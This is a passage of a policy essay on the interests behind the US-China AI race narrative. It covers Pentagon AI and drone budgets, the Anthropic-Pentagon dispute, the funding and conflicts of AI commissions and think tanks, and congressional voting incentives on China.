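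Revenue is a better guide than contract ceilings to what the companies have received. Palantir's revenue grew from $1.9 billion in 2022 to about $4.5 billion in 2025. American government customers, including civilian agencies, paid nearly $1.9 billion of the 2025 total. The company's market value rose much faster, from about $13 billion at the end of 2022 to more than $400 billion three years later, or from about seven times its annual revenue to more than ninety times. At the old multiple it would have been worth a little over $30 billion, so nearly all of the increase came from shareholders' expectations of the future. Investors valued Anduril, a privately held company, at $8.5 billion in December 2022 and $30.5 billion in June 2025.

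Karp and Luckey, who own shares, could therefore gain much more from investors' belief in a long AI contest than from any single contract. But investors had other reasons to buy. Palantir's sales to American businesses more than doubled in 2025, and a company's need for AI to manage its inventory doesn't depend on who wins a race with China.

### What the Pentagon requested

The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024, according to Transformer. Most of the other figures below come from the department's annual budget overviews. The figures don't form a continuous series because the Pentagon changed what it counted. All years are fiscal years, and a dash marks a year without a comparable headline figure.

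| Fiscal year | Requested for AI | Requested for autonomy and drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $0.8 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 2022 | $0.9 billion | – |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | – |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion | – |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | – |
| 2026 | – | $13.4 billion |
| 2027 | – | $53.6 billion |

The two columns cover different things, so they don't show a single trend. Most of the money in the right-hand column is for aircraft, boats and other hardware, some of which needs little AI. The 2027 figure also covers "contested logistics", or getting supplies to troops under attack, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The apparent rise in military AI spending from $1.8 billion to $53.6 billion in two years is mostly due to a change of label and the inclusion of many drones.

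The increase in drone money is real, though, if Congress approves it. Nearly all of the 2027 request is for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, whose budget would rise from $225.9 million the year before to $54.6 billion in some accounts, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) says this is apparently the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office. The office took over from Replicator, a Biden-era programme to field thousands of cheap drones to counter China's larger numbers. Replicator struggled to meet its targets (DroneXL, 2026), so its results are unlikely to explain the increase in its successor's budget.

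The request also does not guarantee contracts. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that most of the money depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Only $1 billion of the total is in the ordinary budget, according to PureSource News. Republicans can pass the rest without Democratic votes only while they control both chambers, and they lose that control in January.

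### Agencies that gain from the threat

Officials, as well as companies, are interested parties. William Niskanen, an economist who had worked at the Pentagon, argued in 1971 that officials tend to seek bigger budgets because their rank, pay and influence grow with the budget.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command fits Niskanen's theory fairly well. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced it on 30 September 2026 as the military's twelfth combatant command. Its commander will hold four-star rank, the highest in peacetime. Each of the services will also set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

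The officials in charge of the Autonomous Warfare Command plan to have it working by 1 October 2027, according to a schedule that Vincent obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They meant to give the services instructions on robotics careers by 4 December and to talk to Congress by the end of that month about "service-like authorities", which would let the command buy equipment and shape careers much as the Army or Navy does. Creating a combatant command requires a law, but the officials wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers without one. Bot Mutiny reports that former defence officials told The Intercept the plan was prone to waste.

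The existing services get new posts from this, but they also have to share control of drones with a rival headquarters. The mission statement, as Vincent quotes it, is about cheap unmanned weapons and "winning the cost exchange", which means using weapons that cost less than what they destroy. It doesn't mention China or a race for AI.

### Other explanations for the spending

The timing of the Pentagon's AI budget requests does not fit well with the idea that contractors' talk of a race drove them. The race narrative was already common in Washington by 2018, and in 2021 Schmidt's commission urged a fivefold increase in Pentagon AI spending, yet the request for 2022 barely changed. The request rose to $1.8 billion in March 2023, four months before Wang testified, so his testimony cannot have caused that increase. The next request was flat, but Congress had capped defence spending by then,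 so this doesn't prove that his testimony had no influence.

The war in Ukraine better explains the jump in drone money. Cheap drones came to cause a large share of the casualties on both sides, and soldiers in other countries noticed. Jules Hurst, the official who presented the 2027 request, told reporters that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield". The money would pay for drone production, trained operators, supply networks and defences against hostile drones, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026). A general who had studied Ukraine would want all of these, while someone who believed the strong race claim would rather spend the money on chips and data centres.

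The war in Ukraine is only a partial explanation, because the United States is not fighting there and Replicator was aimed at China. But planners had reasons to worry about China that had little to do with AI. Its navy has more ships than America's, and it has built large numbers of missiles that could reach American bases in the Pacific. An admiral preparing to defend Taiwan would want thousands of cheap drones even if China stopped developing AI.

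Technical progress matters too, because agencies tend to spend more on a technology once it works. In 2021 language models could do little that an intelligence analyst would trust. By February 2026, national security agencies were using Anthropic's Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Michael Horowitz, a scholar whom He and Heeks cite, made a good-faith argument for spending early, warning that America might take its superiority for granted, as Britain's Royal Navy did when aircraft carriers arrived.

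The race narrative probably affects how easily a request gets approved more than how large it is. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." A member of Congress may hesitate to question a failed drone programme for fear of looking soft on Beijing. Budget tables would show little of this effect, so they can't rule it out.

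### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's experience suggests that warning about China is not a reliable way to win defence business, because the company did not do very well despite having several apparent advantages. Amodei's support for export controls was well known, and Anthropic was the first company to put an advanced model on the government's classified networks. By Amodei's account, it also gave up several hundred million dollars of revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, though this also kept a good product away from possible competitors.

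Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei refused on 26 February. He said that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that today's models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though he acknowledged that such weapons might one day be vital.

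Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei had called the threats contradictory because officials had also threatened to compel Anthropic's cooperation under the Defense Production Act, which made Claude both a danger to national security and essential to it. The Pentagon's case was more reasonable than that contradiction suggests, since a commander could discover during a war that a supplier had forbidden a lawful use of its technology.

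The contract directly at risk was worth $200 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). But Hegseth had posted that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The company replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the formal designation covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Rao had an incentive to make the harm look large, since the company was asking the court for protection.

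In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply chain risk (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and in late November Morse thought the court probably would (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

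Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon was preparing by September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI had the chance to take over the work. Anthropic still went public in November, after warning investors in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "material revenue losses" (Business Standard, 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*).

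Amodei had something to lose by refusing Hegseth's terms, so his refusal is evidence of how much he valued the two restrictions. It is weaker evidence of his view of China, because someone who feared China above all might have accepted the terms. Hegseth's conduct is also hard to reconcile with the strong race claim. An official who thought a few months' lead in AI would decide the future would hesitate to remove one of the best American models from classified networks. Either Hegseth expected other companies' models to do nearly as well, or he cared more about who set the terms.

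## Who funds the commissions and think tanks that urge competition

Members of Congress expect companies to ask for things that benefit themselves. They tend to trust expert commissions and think tanks more, because their members are supposed to act in the public interest. Since 2018, two congressional commissions have urged America to beat China at AI. Several of the commissioners worked for or invested in companies that could profit from their advice. Another ran a research centre that existed because of one rich donor.

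### How a commission's advice becomes law

The wording of the statute that creates a congressional commission partly determines the commission's advice. In the defence act for 2019, Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security (quoted in HSToday). Commissioners with that task could argue about how to advance military AI but could hardly recommend less of it. Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, the defence secretary chose two and the commerce secretary chose one.

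Federal agencies then lent the commission civilian and military staff, and members of Congress "worked closely" with it, according to Bajraktari's *Letter from the Executive Director*. The final report of March 2021 came with a funding table and draft legislation, both listed in NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints*, so a sympathetic legislator could copy a clause into a bill. Jim Langevin, a Democrat, and Elise Stefanik, a Republican, who had created the commission, added nearly a dozen of its proposals to a House committee's version of the defence bill that year, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC’s FY ‘22 NDAA*. Congress passes a defence act every year, which makes it a convenient way to enact proposals that would never get a vote of their own.

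A commission can shape law without corporate money or a rivalry with China. In the same 2019 act, Congress created another commission, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, to advise on defence against hackers. By December 2023, 58 of its 82 recommendations had become law or were about to, according to Senator Angus King's office (2023). A memo from FDD (2025), a hawkish think tank, attributes such success partly to staff with long experience in Congress. It also helped that King and three other commissioners were sitting legislators who could vote for the recommendations.

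### The AI commission and its members

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the NSCAI. The vice-chair, Robert Work, was a former deputy defence secretary who sat on the board of the weapons maker Raytheon. The commissioners also included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Andrew Moore, who ran AI for Google's cloud business; and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist. The other nine came from universities, research institutes, investment firms and government.

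In December 2022 the Pentagon picked Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud-computing work worth up to $9 billion. The Pentagon had been trying to buy a commercial cloud since 2017, before the commission existed, and few other American companies could have supplied one, so the coincidence is less suspicious than it looks. But the size of the deal does show how much these companies stood to gain from a military that used more AI.

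When reporters asked about this, Horvitz said that the commission had consulted academics and civil-society groups, and that he had abstained from the recommendations on the government's relations with the private sector, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). VentureBeat reported that Moore and Horvitz abstained from two chapters but did not mention abstentions by Catz or Jassy. The commission had tried to meet in private until the civil-liberties group EPIC sued and a judge ordered it to open its meetings and records.

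The report made the weak race claim. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas" and took seriously its ambition to lead within a decade. When the commissioners approved the report, Schmidt said America was ahead but China was catching up. The commissioners wanted non-defence spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories. They also wanted a White House technology council under the vice president and a new university to train technical staff for the government. Schmidt and Work expected hundreds of billions of dollars in federal spending to follow.

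Some of the commissioners' proposals went beyond what a technology company would obviously request. They proposed privacy assessments and an independent auditor for the government's AI systems, though EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021) objected that they proposed no binding limits on AI use. The commissioners also warned that only a few big companies might be able to afford major breakthroughs, and suggested shared computing for everyone else, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle could have sold to the government.

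The commission counted more than 19 of its recommendations in the defence act for 2021, according to ExecutiveGov (2021). Congress passed that act two months before the final report, so the count covers earlier advice. Many of the measures were modest. The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) mentions tests of recruits' computational thinking and AI training for personnel departments. The next year's act required the Pentagon to tell Congress whether it intended to carry out each of the final recommendations, according to Stanford HAI.

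The commission had less success with its expensive proposals. Congress created a scholarship programme for students at existing universities instead of a new university. The White House council was never set up, and non-defence AI research received far less than $32 billion a year. The exception was chips, for which Congress approved about $52 billion in 2022. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* says Schmidt and his associates played a major role in that law. But senators from both parties had introduced a version in June 2020, and the 2021 shortage of chips for cars would have been a strong argument for it even without Schmidt and his associates.

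### Schmidt's investments and the commission's successor

Schmidt kept investing in AI while he chaired the commission. He and his business partners put more than $2 billion into AI companies, according to *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO’s Conflicts of Interest* (2022), published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Warren connected these investments to $75 million that the Senate's version of a defence bill set aside to carry out the commission's advice. If a tenth of that money had gone to Schmidt's companies, they would have received $7.5 million, less than half a percent of what he and his partners had invested. He had much more to gain from a widespread belief that AI was vital and that the government would buy a lot of it. Warren wrote that his investments created an appearance of profiteering, but she did not show that he had broken a rule.

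Schmidt also had money in Chinese AI. In 2019 his family foundation put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese investment firm with large AI holdings, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. That November, two weeks after he and Work had warned Congress about China, Schmidt flew to Beijing. According to a Chinese university's summary, he told a former deputy foreign minister that America should treat China as a competitor, not an enemy. An assistant at his private venture, Schmidt Futures, had asked the commission's staff to suggest people he could meet there "in a personal capacity", and a research director agreed to help.

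The request for help is troubling, because federal ethics rules bar officials from using government staff for private purposes. The investment is weaker evidence about Schmidt's sincerity. Someone who thinks Chinese AI companies are formidable may both buy their shares and warn Congress about them. It is harder to explain why someone worried about Chinese surveillance would invest in a firm that had backed a maker of face-recognition software for Chinese police. The Tech Transparency Project goes too far when it suggests that Chinese AI companies may indirectly fund Schmidt's think tank. The foundation's stake was worth slightly less than the foundation had paid for it, and Schmidt was rich enough not to need the money.

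That think tank is the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Schmidt founded with his own money when the commission closed in October 2021. It hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff, including its director, Yll Bajraktari. Its model was the Rockefeller Special Studies Project of the 1950s, whose director, Henry Kissinger, encouraged Schmidt to repeat it. In January 1958, Kissinger's panel warned that the Soviet Union was overtaking America militarily and called for defence spending to rise by about $3 billion a year. Such warnings contributed to the fear of a missile gap. In *What We Do*, SCSP promises to "recapture the competitive mindset" of past eras.

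The think tank kept pressing for the commission's unmet recommendations. In October 2023, *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari* again asked senators for the $32 billion and the White House council. The four senators who had invited Bajraktari adopted the $32 billion as a goal the following May, but Congress did not appropriate it. SCSP also runs a large annual exhibition in Washington where, according to Fortune (2025), AI companies meet officials who might buy from them. In March 2026, it set up a task force on jobs with the chipmaker Nvidia. Unlike Schmidt's commission, which was temporary and had to open its meetings to the public after EPIC's lawsuit, SCSP can meet in private and continue for as long as Schmidt funds it.

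### A Manhattan Project without a German bomb

Congress created the older, permanent U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the national security implications of trade with China, so its members are bound to look for dangers. In November 2024 they issued 32 recommendations, the first of which was a Manhattan Project for AGI. They wanted the leading AI companies to receive long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*.

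In the relevant chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commissioners argue that whichever country leads in key technologies will "tip the balance of power in its favor". This is a reason to want AGI first if it works as hoped, but it is not evidence that China is trying to build it. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages recommending that America race for it. The report also mistakenly refers to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and describes OpenAI, a company, as a model. This doesn't prove the recommendation wrong, but it suggests that the commission did not have an AI specialist check its most ambitious proposal.

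One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." They noted that he was also a senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. Helberg did not reply when Obsolete asked him for comment. Palantir would probably have found work in a crash programme, since it sells software to the agencies that would run one, but companies that build the largest models, such as OpenAI, had more to gain.

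Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that he had "put this idea on the table", so it does not seem to have originated with Helberg. Kuiken, a former national security adviser to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, had urged his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than they had thought.

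This is an argument for insurance, which can be sensible even when the disaster is unlikely. But a buyer normally asks what the policy costs and whether it might make the disaster more likely. The commissioners did not say what their proposal would cost. When Axios asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. His preference about who should own AGI is reasonable, but it doesn't help if nobody can control it. His reasoning is also very hard to refute, because someone who expects to be surprised can treat a lack of evidence about China as a reason to hurry.

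Congress does not appear to have funded the project. Trump compared his Genesis Mission of November 2025 to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI. Congress told the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI, but LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the committee has no dedicated staff or budget and might meet only three or four times before its report is due in January 2027.

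### Money from a donor who fears catastrophe

Jason Matheny, another member of Schmidt's commission, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford and was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET began in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, spends much of its money on preventing global catastrophes such as engineered pandemics and uncontrollable AI.

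Matheny later worked in Biden's White House and in 2022 became president of RAND, a research organisation that has advised the Pentagon since the 1940s. *Politico* reported that RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biological threats. The foundation also funds the Horizon fellowships, which pay for AI specialists to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, also from CSET, joined the White House under Biden too. According to Transformer, *WIRED* traced the chip export controls of October 2022 largely to Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan. In 2021, Schmidt's commission had asked for tighter controls on chip-making equipment.

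Defence contractors also pay for research. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less military foreign policy, counted at least $34.7 million given by Pentagon contractors to the 50 leading American foreign-policy think tanks between 2019 and 2023. The Atlantic Council, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and CSIS received the most. If a scholar at one of them persuades the Air Force to buy more bombers, the manufacturer makes money. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, earns nothing if its grantees persuade officials to test AI models for dangerous abilities, so in Yandle's terms its donor, Moskovitz, is much closer to the Baptists than to the bootleggers.

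Critics still object, partly because so much of the money comes from one foundation. Suppose a senator's aide on a Horizon fellowship reads a CSET paper and then calls an expert at RAND. The same foundation has helped pay for all three of these sources of advice, so they are less independent than they seem to the senator. If the foundation is wrong about AI, all three may be wrong in the same way.

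The critics also object to the network's ties to Anthropic, which benefits when export controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former head of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz was an early investor, though he has reportedly moved much of his stake into a nonprofit. Chhabra joined Anthropic after leaving the White House. These ties give the network a reason to favour Anthropic, but they don't explain its original interest in AI. CSET opened two years before Anthropic was founded, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, now Anthropic's main rival.

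These organisations exchanged ideas as well as people. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei proposed that democracies scale up AI quickly, deny their rivals chips, and then offer them a share of the benefits in return for political reform. He credited the idea to a RAND draft. Amadori and colleagues cite another RAND paper, *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems*, as one of the texts describing the weapons AGI might make possible. A donor who fears uncontrolled AI could therefore end up funding arguments that make governments hurry to build it.

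The recipients reply that donors do not dictate their findings. RAND takes in more than $300 million a year, most of it from the American government, and Open Philanthropy provided less than 5%. That is a good answer to the charge that the foundation controls RAND, but the Pentagon, a RAND customer, also has its own interests. Horizon takes no policy positions and lets the offices where its fellows work decide their duties. CSET's researchers have not all supported the race narrative. Responsible Statecraft quotes Helen Toner, one of CSET's leaders, warning that a "groundless sense of anxiety" about China should not drive American AI regulation.

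### From industry into Trump's government

Trump recruited his AI officials mostly from technology companies and the firms that invest in them. David Sacks, his first AI adviser, was a venture capitalist who had worked at PayPal with Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios came from Scale AI, and Helberg moved from Palantir to a senior post at the State Department.

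Sacks kept his job at his investment firm while he advised the president. In November 2025 *The New York Times* counted 708 technology investments he still held, directly or through the firm, at least 449 of them in companies with some connection to AI. The White House had given him ethics waivers because it judged his remaining interests too small to affect his judgment. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money. Both may be true, but the waivers don't solve the problem that an adviser who speeds up data centres and discourages state AI laws helps hundreds of companies at once, including many he has invested in.

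These officials' careers predict their policies better than their views of the race do. Biden's advisers from CSET wanted to deny China chips, whereas Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology and argued that this could include selling some chips to China. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction" and said it had been effectively disproved. An investor in hundreds of ordinary software companies benefits little from the strong race claim, which might lead the government to put a few laboratories under military control. The weak claim suits such an investor better because it supports more sales and fewer rules.

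A government official may also have held his views before he took the industry job that seems to explain them. Kratsios worked for Thiel, then served as chief technology officer in Trump's first administration, where he helped launch a national plan for American leadership in AI in 2019. He joined Scale AI in 2021, and the company may have hired him for the views and contacts he already had.

After serving as Trump's national security adviser, Robert O'Brien co-founded the consulting firm American Global Strategies, which published *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*. The paper warns about Chinese AI and proposes light regulation, a "light regulatory touch" in antitrust, freedom to train on copyrighted work, and looser export controls. Many AI and chip companies want these policies. A consultant might recommend them sincerely, but readers would need to know who the firm's clients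 were before giving its advice the same weight as a university's.

### Who pays the sceptics

The Quincy Institute publishes Responsible Statecraft, which has accused Schmidt, his commission and SCSP of promoting speed over safety. The institute started in 2019 with money from the foundations of the liberal George Soros and the libertarian Charles Koch, billionaires who agree on little besides their opposition to America's long wars. Neither man makes money directly when Washington worries less about Chinese AI, but Quincy's staff are as predisposed against a bigger military as Raytheon's are in favor of one.

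AI Now, which doubts the race narrative because companies use it against regulation, has received grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations. Its two founders worked at Google and Microsoft when they started it in 2017. In remarks reproduced by the institute, Amba Kak, who now helps run it, predicted before the Action Plan came out that officials would answer every worry about jobs, air or children with "But what about China?" The institute mainly studies corporate power, and foundations that care about that subject fund it. Its researchers therefore have a professional reason to conclude that companies are behind the race narrative, just as Kuiken's commission has one to conclude that China is behind a threat.

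Coefficient Giving has funded CSET and RAND, but it also funds Transformer, a publication that calls the race overstated. That makes it less likely that Moskovitz is buying support for the race narrative. Transformer's criticism is still compatible with his foundation's main concern, since an unnecessary race would make an AI catastrophe more likely. An investigation that embarrassed Coefficient Giving would be a better test of Transformer's independence.

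### Does the money change the conclusions?

A donor can affect research by changing what scholars write or by choosing scholars who already agree. The best evidence on how funding affects research comes from medicine, where researchers can compare many trials of similar products. In a 2017 Cochrane review, studies sponsored by drug and device manufacturers were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions than other studies. This may be partly because companies sponsor trials of the products most likely to work. Think tank research is harder to compare, because nobody repeats the same study of Chinese AI strategy with different donors.

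In *No Such Thing as a Free Donation?* (2022), a study of research on nuclear weapons, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas examined the funding of leading foreign-policy think tanks and interviewed current and former staff and grant-makers. They found that money from interested parties restricted intellectual freedom through outright censorship, self-censorship and the filtering out of some perspectives in advance. Interviews can show that these things happen, but not how often, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk.

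The best-known case from technology policy involves Schmidt. In June 2017 Barry Lynn, who studied monopolies at the think tank New America, praised a European fine against Google. Google, Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million over the years, and Schmidt had been its chairman. *The New York Times* reported that Schmidt complained to New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, who soon told Lynn that his team of about ten had to leave. Slaughter said she did this because Lynn had not been open with colleagues, not because of his views on Google, and Google denied any part in the decision. Whatever her motive, New America's staff now had reason to think that criticising a donor might put their jobs at risk.

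Think tanks usually answer such stories by pointing to their rules. CNAS, for example, publishes a list of donors and keeps sole editorial control over its work. These rules can stop a contractor from rewriting a report, but they do little to stop donors from influencing which experts get hired. This influence doesn't require any expert to write dishonestly or any donor to ask to see a draft. Ten young China specialists might be split evenly over whether Beijing is racing to AGI. If a donor funds permanent jobs for the five who think it is, and the others leave for banks and law firms, then ten years later all the experts a senator can consult will agree that there is a race.

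Matheny's career fits this pattern better than the idea that funders bought his opinions. He was working on threats to human survival well before Open Philanthropy gave CSET its $55 million, so the foundation had no need to change his mind. The money increased the number of researchers he could hire in Washington and the number available when Biden needed staff.

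## Why members of Congress in both parties take a hard line on China

Members of Congress, unlike the experts who recommend policies, have to vote on them and then seek re-election. They often vote with unusual unity on China. In February 2023, after a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States, the House voted 419 to 0 to condemn China. Members had good reason to object to the balloon, and objecting carried almost no political risk.

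Suppose a congresswoman votes against a resolution on China because she finds its wording careless. Her next opponent can claim in a thirty-second advertisement that she sided with Beijing, and she would need several minutes to explain her objection. If she votes for the resolution, nobody will make an advertisement about her vote.

In April 2020 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which helps elect Republican senators, sent candidates a 57-page memo that advised them to answer questions about the coronavirus by attacking China. Many candidates were probably angry at China anyway, since Chinese officials had suppressed early warnings about the disease. But the memo also gave them a way to avoid defending Trump's handling of the pandemic.

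A politician who wants to cooperate with China can expect criticism. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, according to Transformer. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said that Chinese propaganda was turning Americans against data centres and that Sanders was helping it. Experts quoted in Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* found it far-fetched that China was driving the opposition. Still, such criticism might have deterred a senator with a less secure seat from holding the panel.

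### What voters think

Most Americans dislike China, though fewer do than a few years ago. *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) reports that 71% had an unfavourable opinion in March 2026, down from 83% in 2023. The parties differ more on how dangerous China is. In January, 44% of Republicans called China an enemy, compared with 14% of Democrats. The Democratic share had halved in two years, and most Democrats call China a competitor.

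When pollsters ask about AI leadership on its own, most people say it matters. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated its importance at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. People who knew more about AI were no more worried about China leading in it, so the worry probably has more to do with China than with AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which used a different question, only 43% thought it extremely or very important for America to lead, and another 34% thought it somewhat important.

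Competing with China draws less support when people can compare it with other goals. In a September 2026 poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China, the lowest share for any of the six goals that Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

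Some pollsters have asked people to choose between regulation and the lead over China. In April 2026, Change Research, which works mainly for progressive clients, found that most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). In another of its polls a year earlier, most voters wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down. Napolitan News (2026), run by Scott Rasmussen, a pollster popular with conservatives, got a closer result in March, when 43% thought light regulation was the bigger risk and 33% were more worried that strict rules might help China.

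Few people seem to base their vote on China. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' concerns before the midterms. A member of Congress can therefore talk about beating China without pleasing or offending many voters, but she takes a risk if she uses China as a reason to oppose AI safety rules.

The incentive is stronger in Republican primaries. According to Pew, 54% of Republicans think American leadership in AI is extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. The share is 56% among Americans aged 65 and over, more than twice the share among those under 30. Older people are also much more likely to vote in primaries.

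### Does the word "China" get bills passed?

Samm Sacks has remarked that attaching the word China to anything gets it done, and Marc Andreessen describes a similar effect in his own meetings. According to Responsible Statecraft, he says that when he brings up China, policymakers stop favouring AI regulation and start talking about beating the Chinese. He may be right, but he is judging his own persuasiveness, and politicians have reasons to be agreeable to a rich donor.

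The record of bills about China does not support Sacks's remark. CSIS's *All Bark and No Bite?* examined 574 such bills introduced between January 2023 and August 2024. The House passed 25, and five became law. Those five are less than 1% of the total, while Congress usually enacts 1% or 2% of all bills, so mentioning China does not appear to improve a bill's chances.

In September 2024 House leaders held a "China Week", with votes on 25 bills. They used a procedure meant for uncontroversial measures, which requires a two-thirds majority, according to Morgan Lewis' *US House of Representatives Holds ‘China Week’* (2024). The House voted 413 to 3 for a bill to review the legal privileges of Hong Kong's trade offices, Straight Arrow News reported in *Congress tries to counter China’s cheating, theft with new bills*. The bill did not pass the Senate.

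The BIOSECURE Act, which was meant to keep federal money from certain Chinese biotechnology firms, passed the House that week by a narrower margin, 306 to 81. One of the firms was building a factory in Worcester, Massachusetts. Jim McGovern, whose district includes Worcester, spoke against the bill and objected that nobody had explained how the firms were chosen. His objection was reasonable, but the two votes also suggest that members are less united when a bill would cost their constituents money.

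Sobolik's *Congress Must Cut the Cronyism on China Policy* lists House leaders' three China priorities for the end of that year: closing trade loopholes, cutting ties with Chinese biotechnology companies and restricting American investment in China. Congress adjourned without enacting any of them. A year later, it put versions of the biotechnology and investment measures into the annual defence act.

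Much of Congress's China policy becomes law as part of larger bills. The defence act for 2024 contained about 200 provisions related to China, by CSIS's account, and Congress passed the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app in a package with aid for Ukraine. Some of the most important measures do not mention China. CSIS's *Thunder Out of Congress on China* cites two 2018 laws on foreign investment and technology exports, which legislators wrote with China in mind and passed inside a defence bill.

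Sacks's remark therefore describes bills about China poorly, but it may better describe provisions that already have other supporters and can be added to a bill Congress has to pass. Even then, the China argument can fail, as it did with the moratorium on state AI laws. A proper test would compare similar proposals that differ only in whether their sponsors mentioned China, but such pairs are rare.

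### The CHIPS and Science Act

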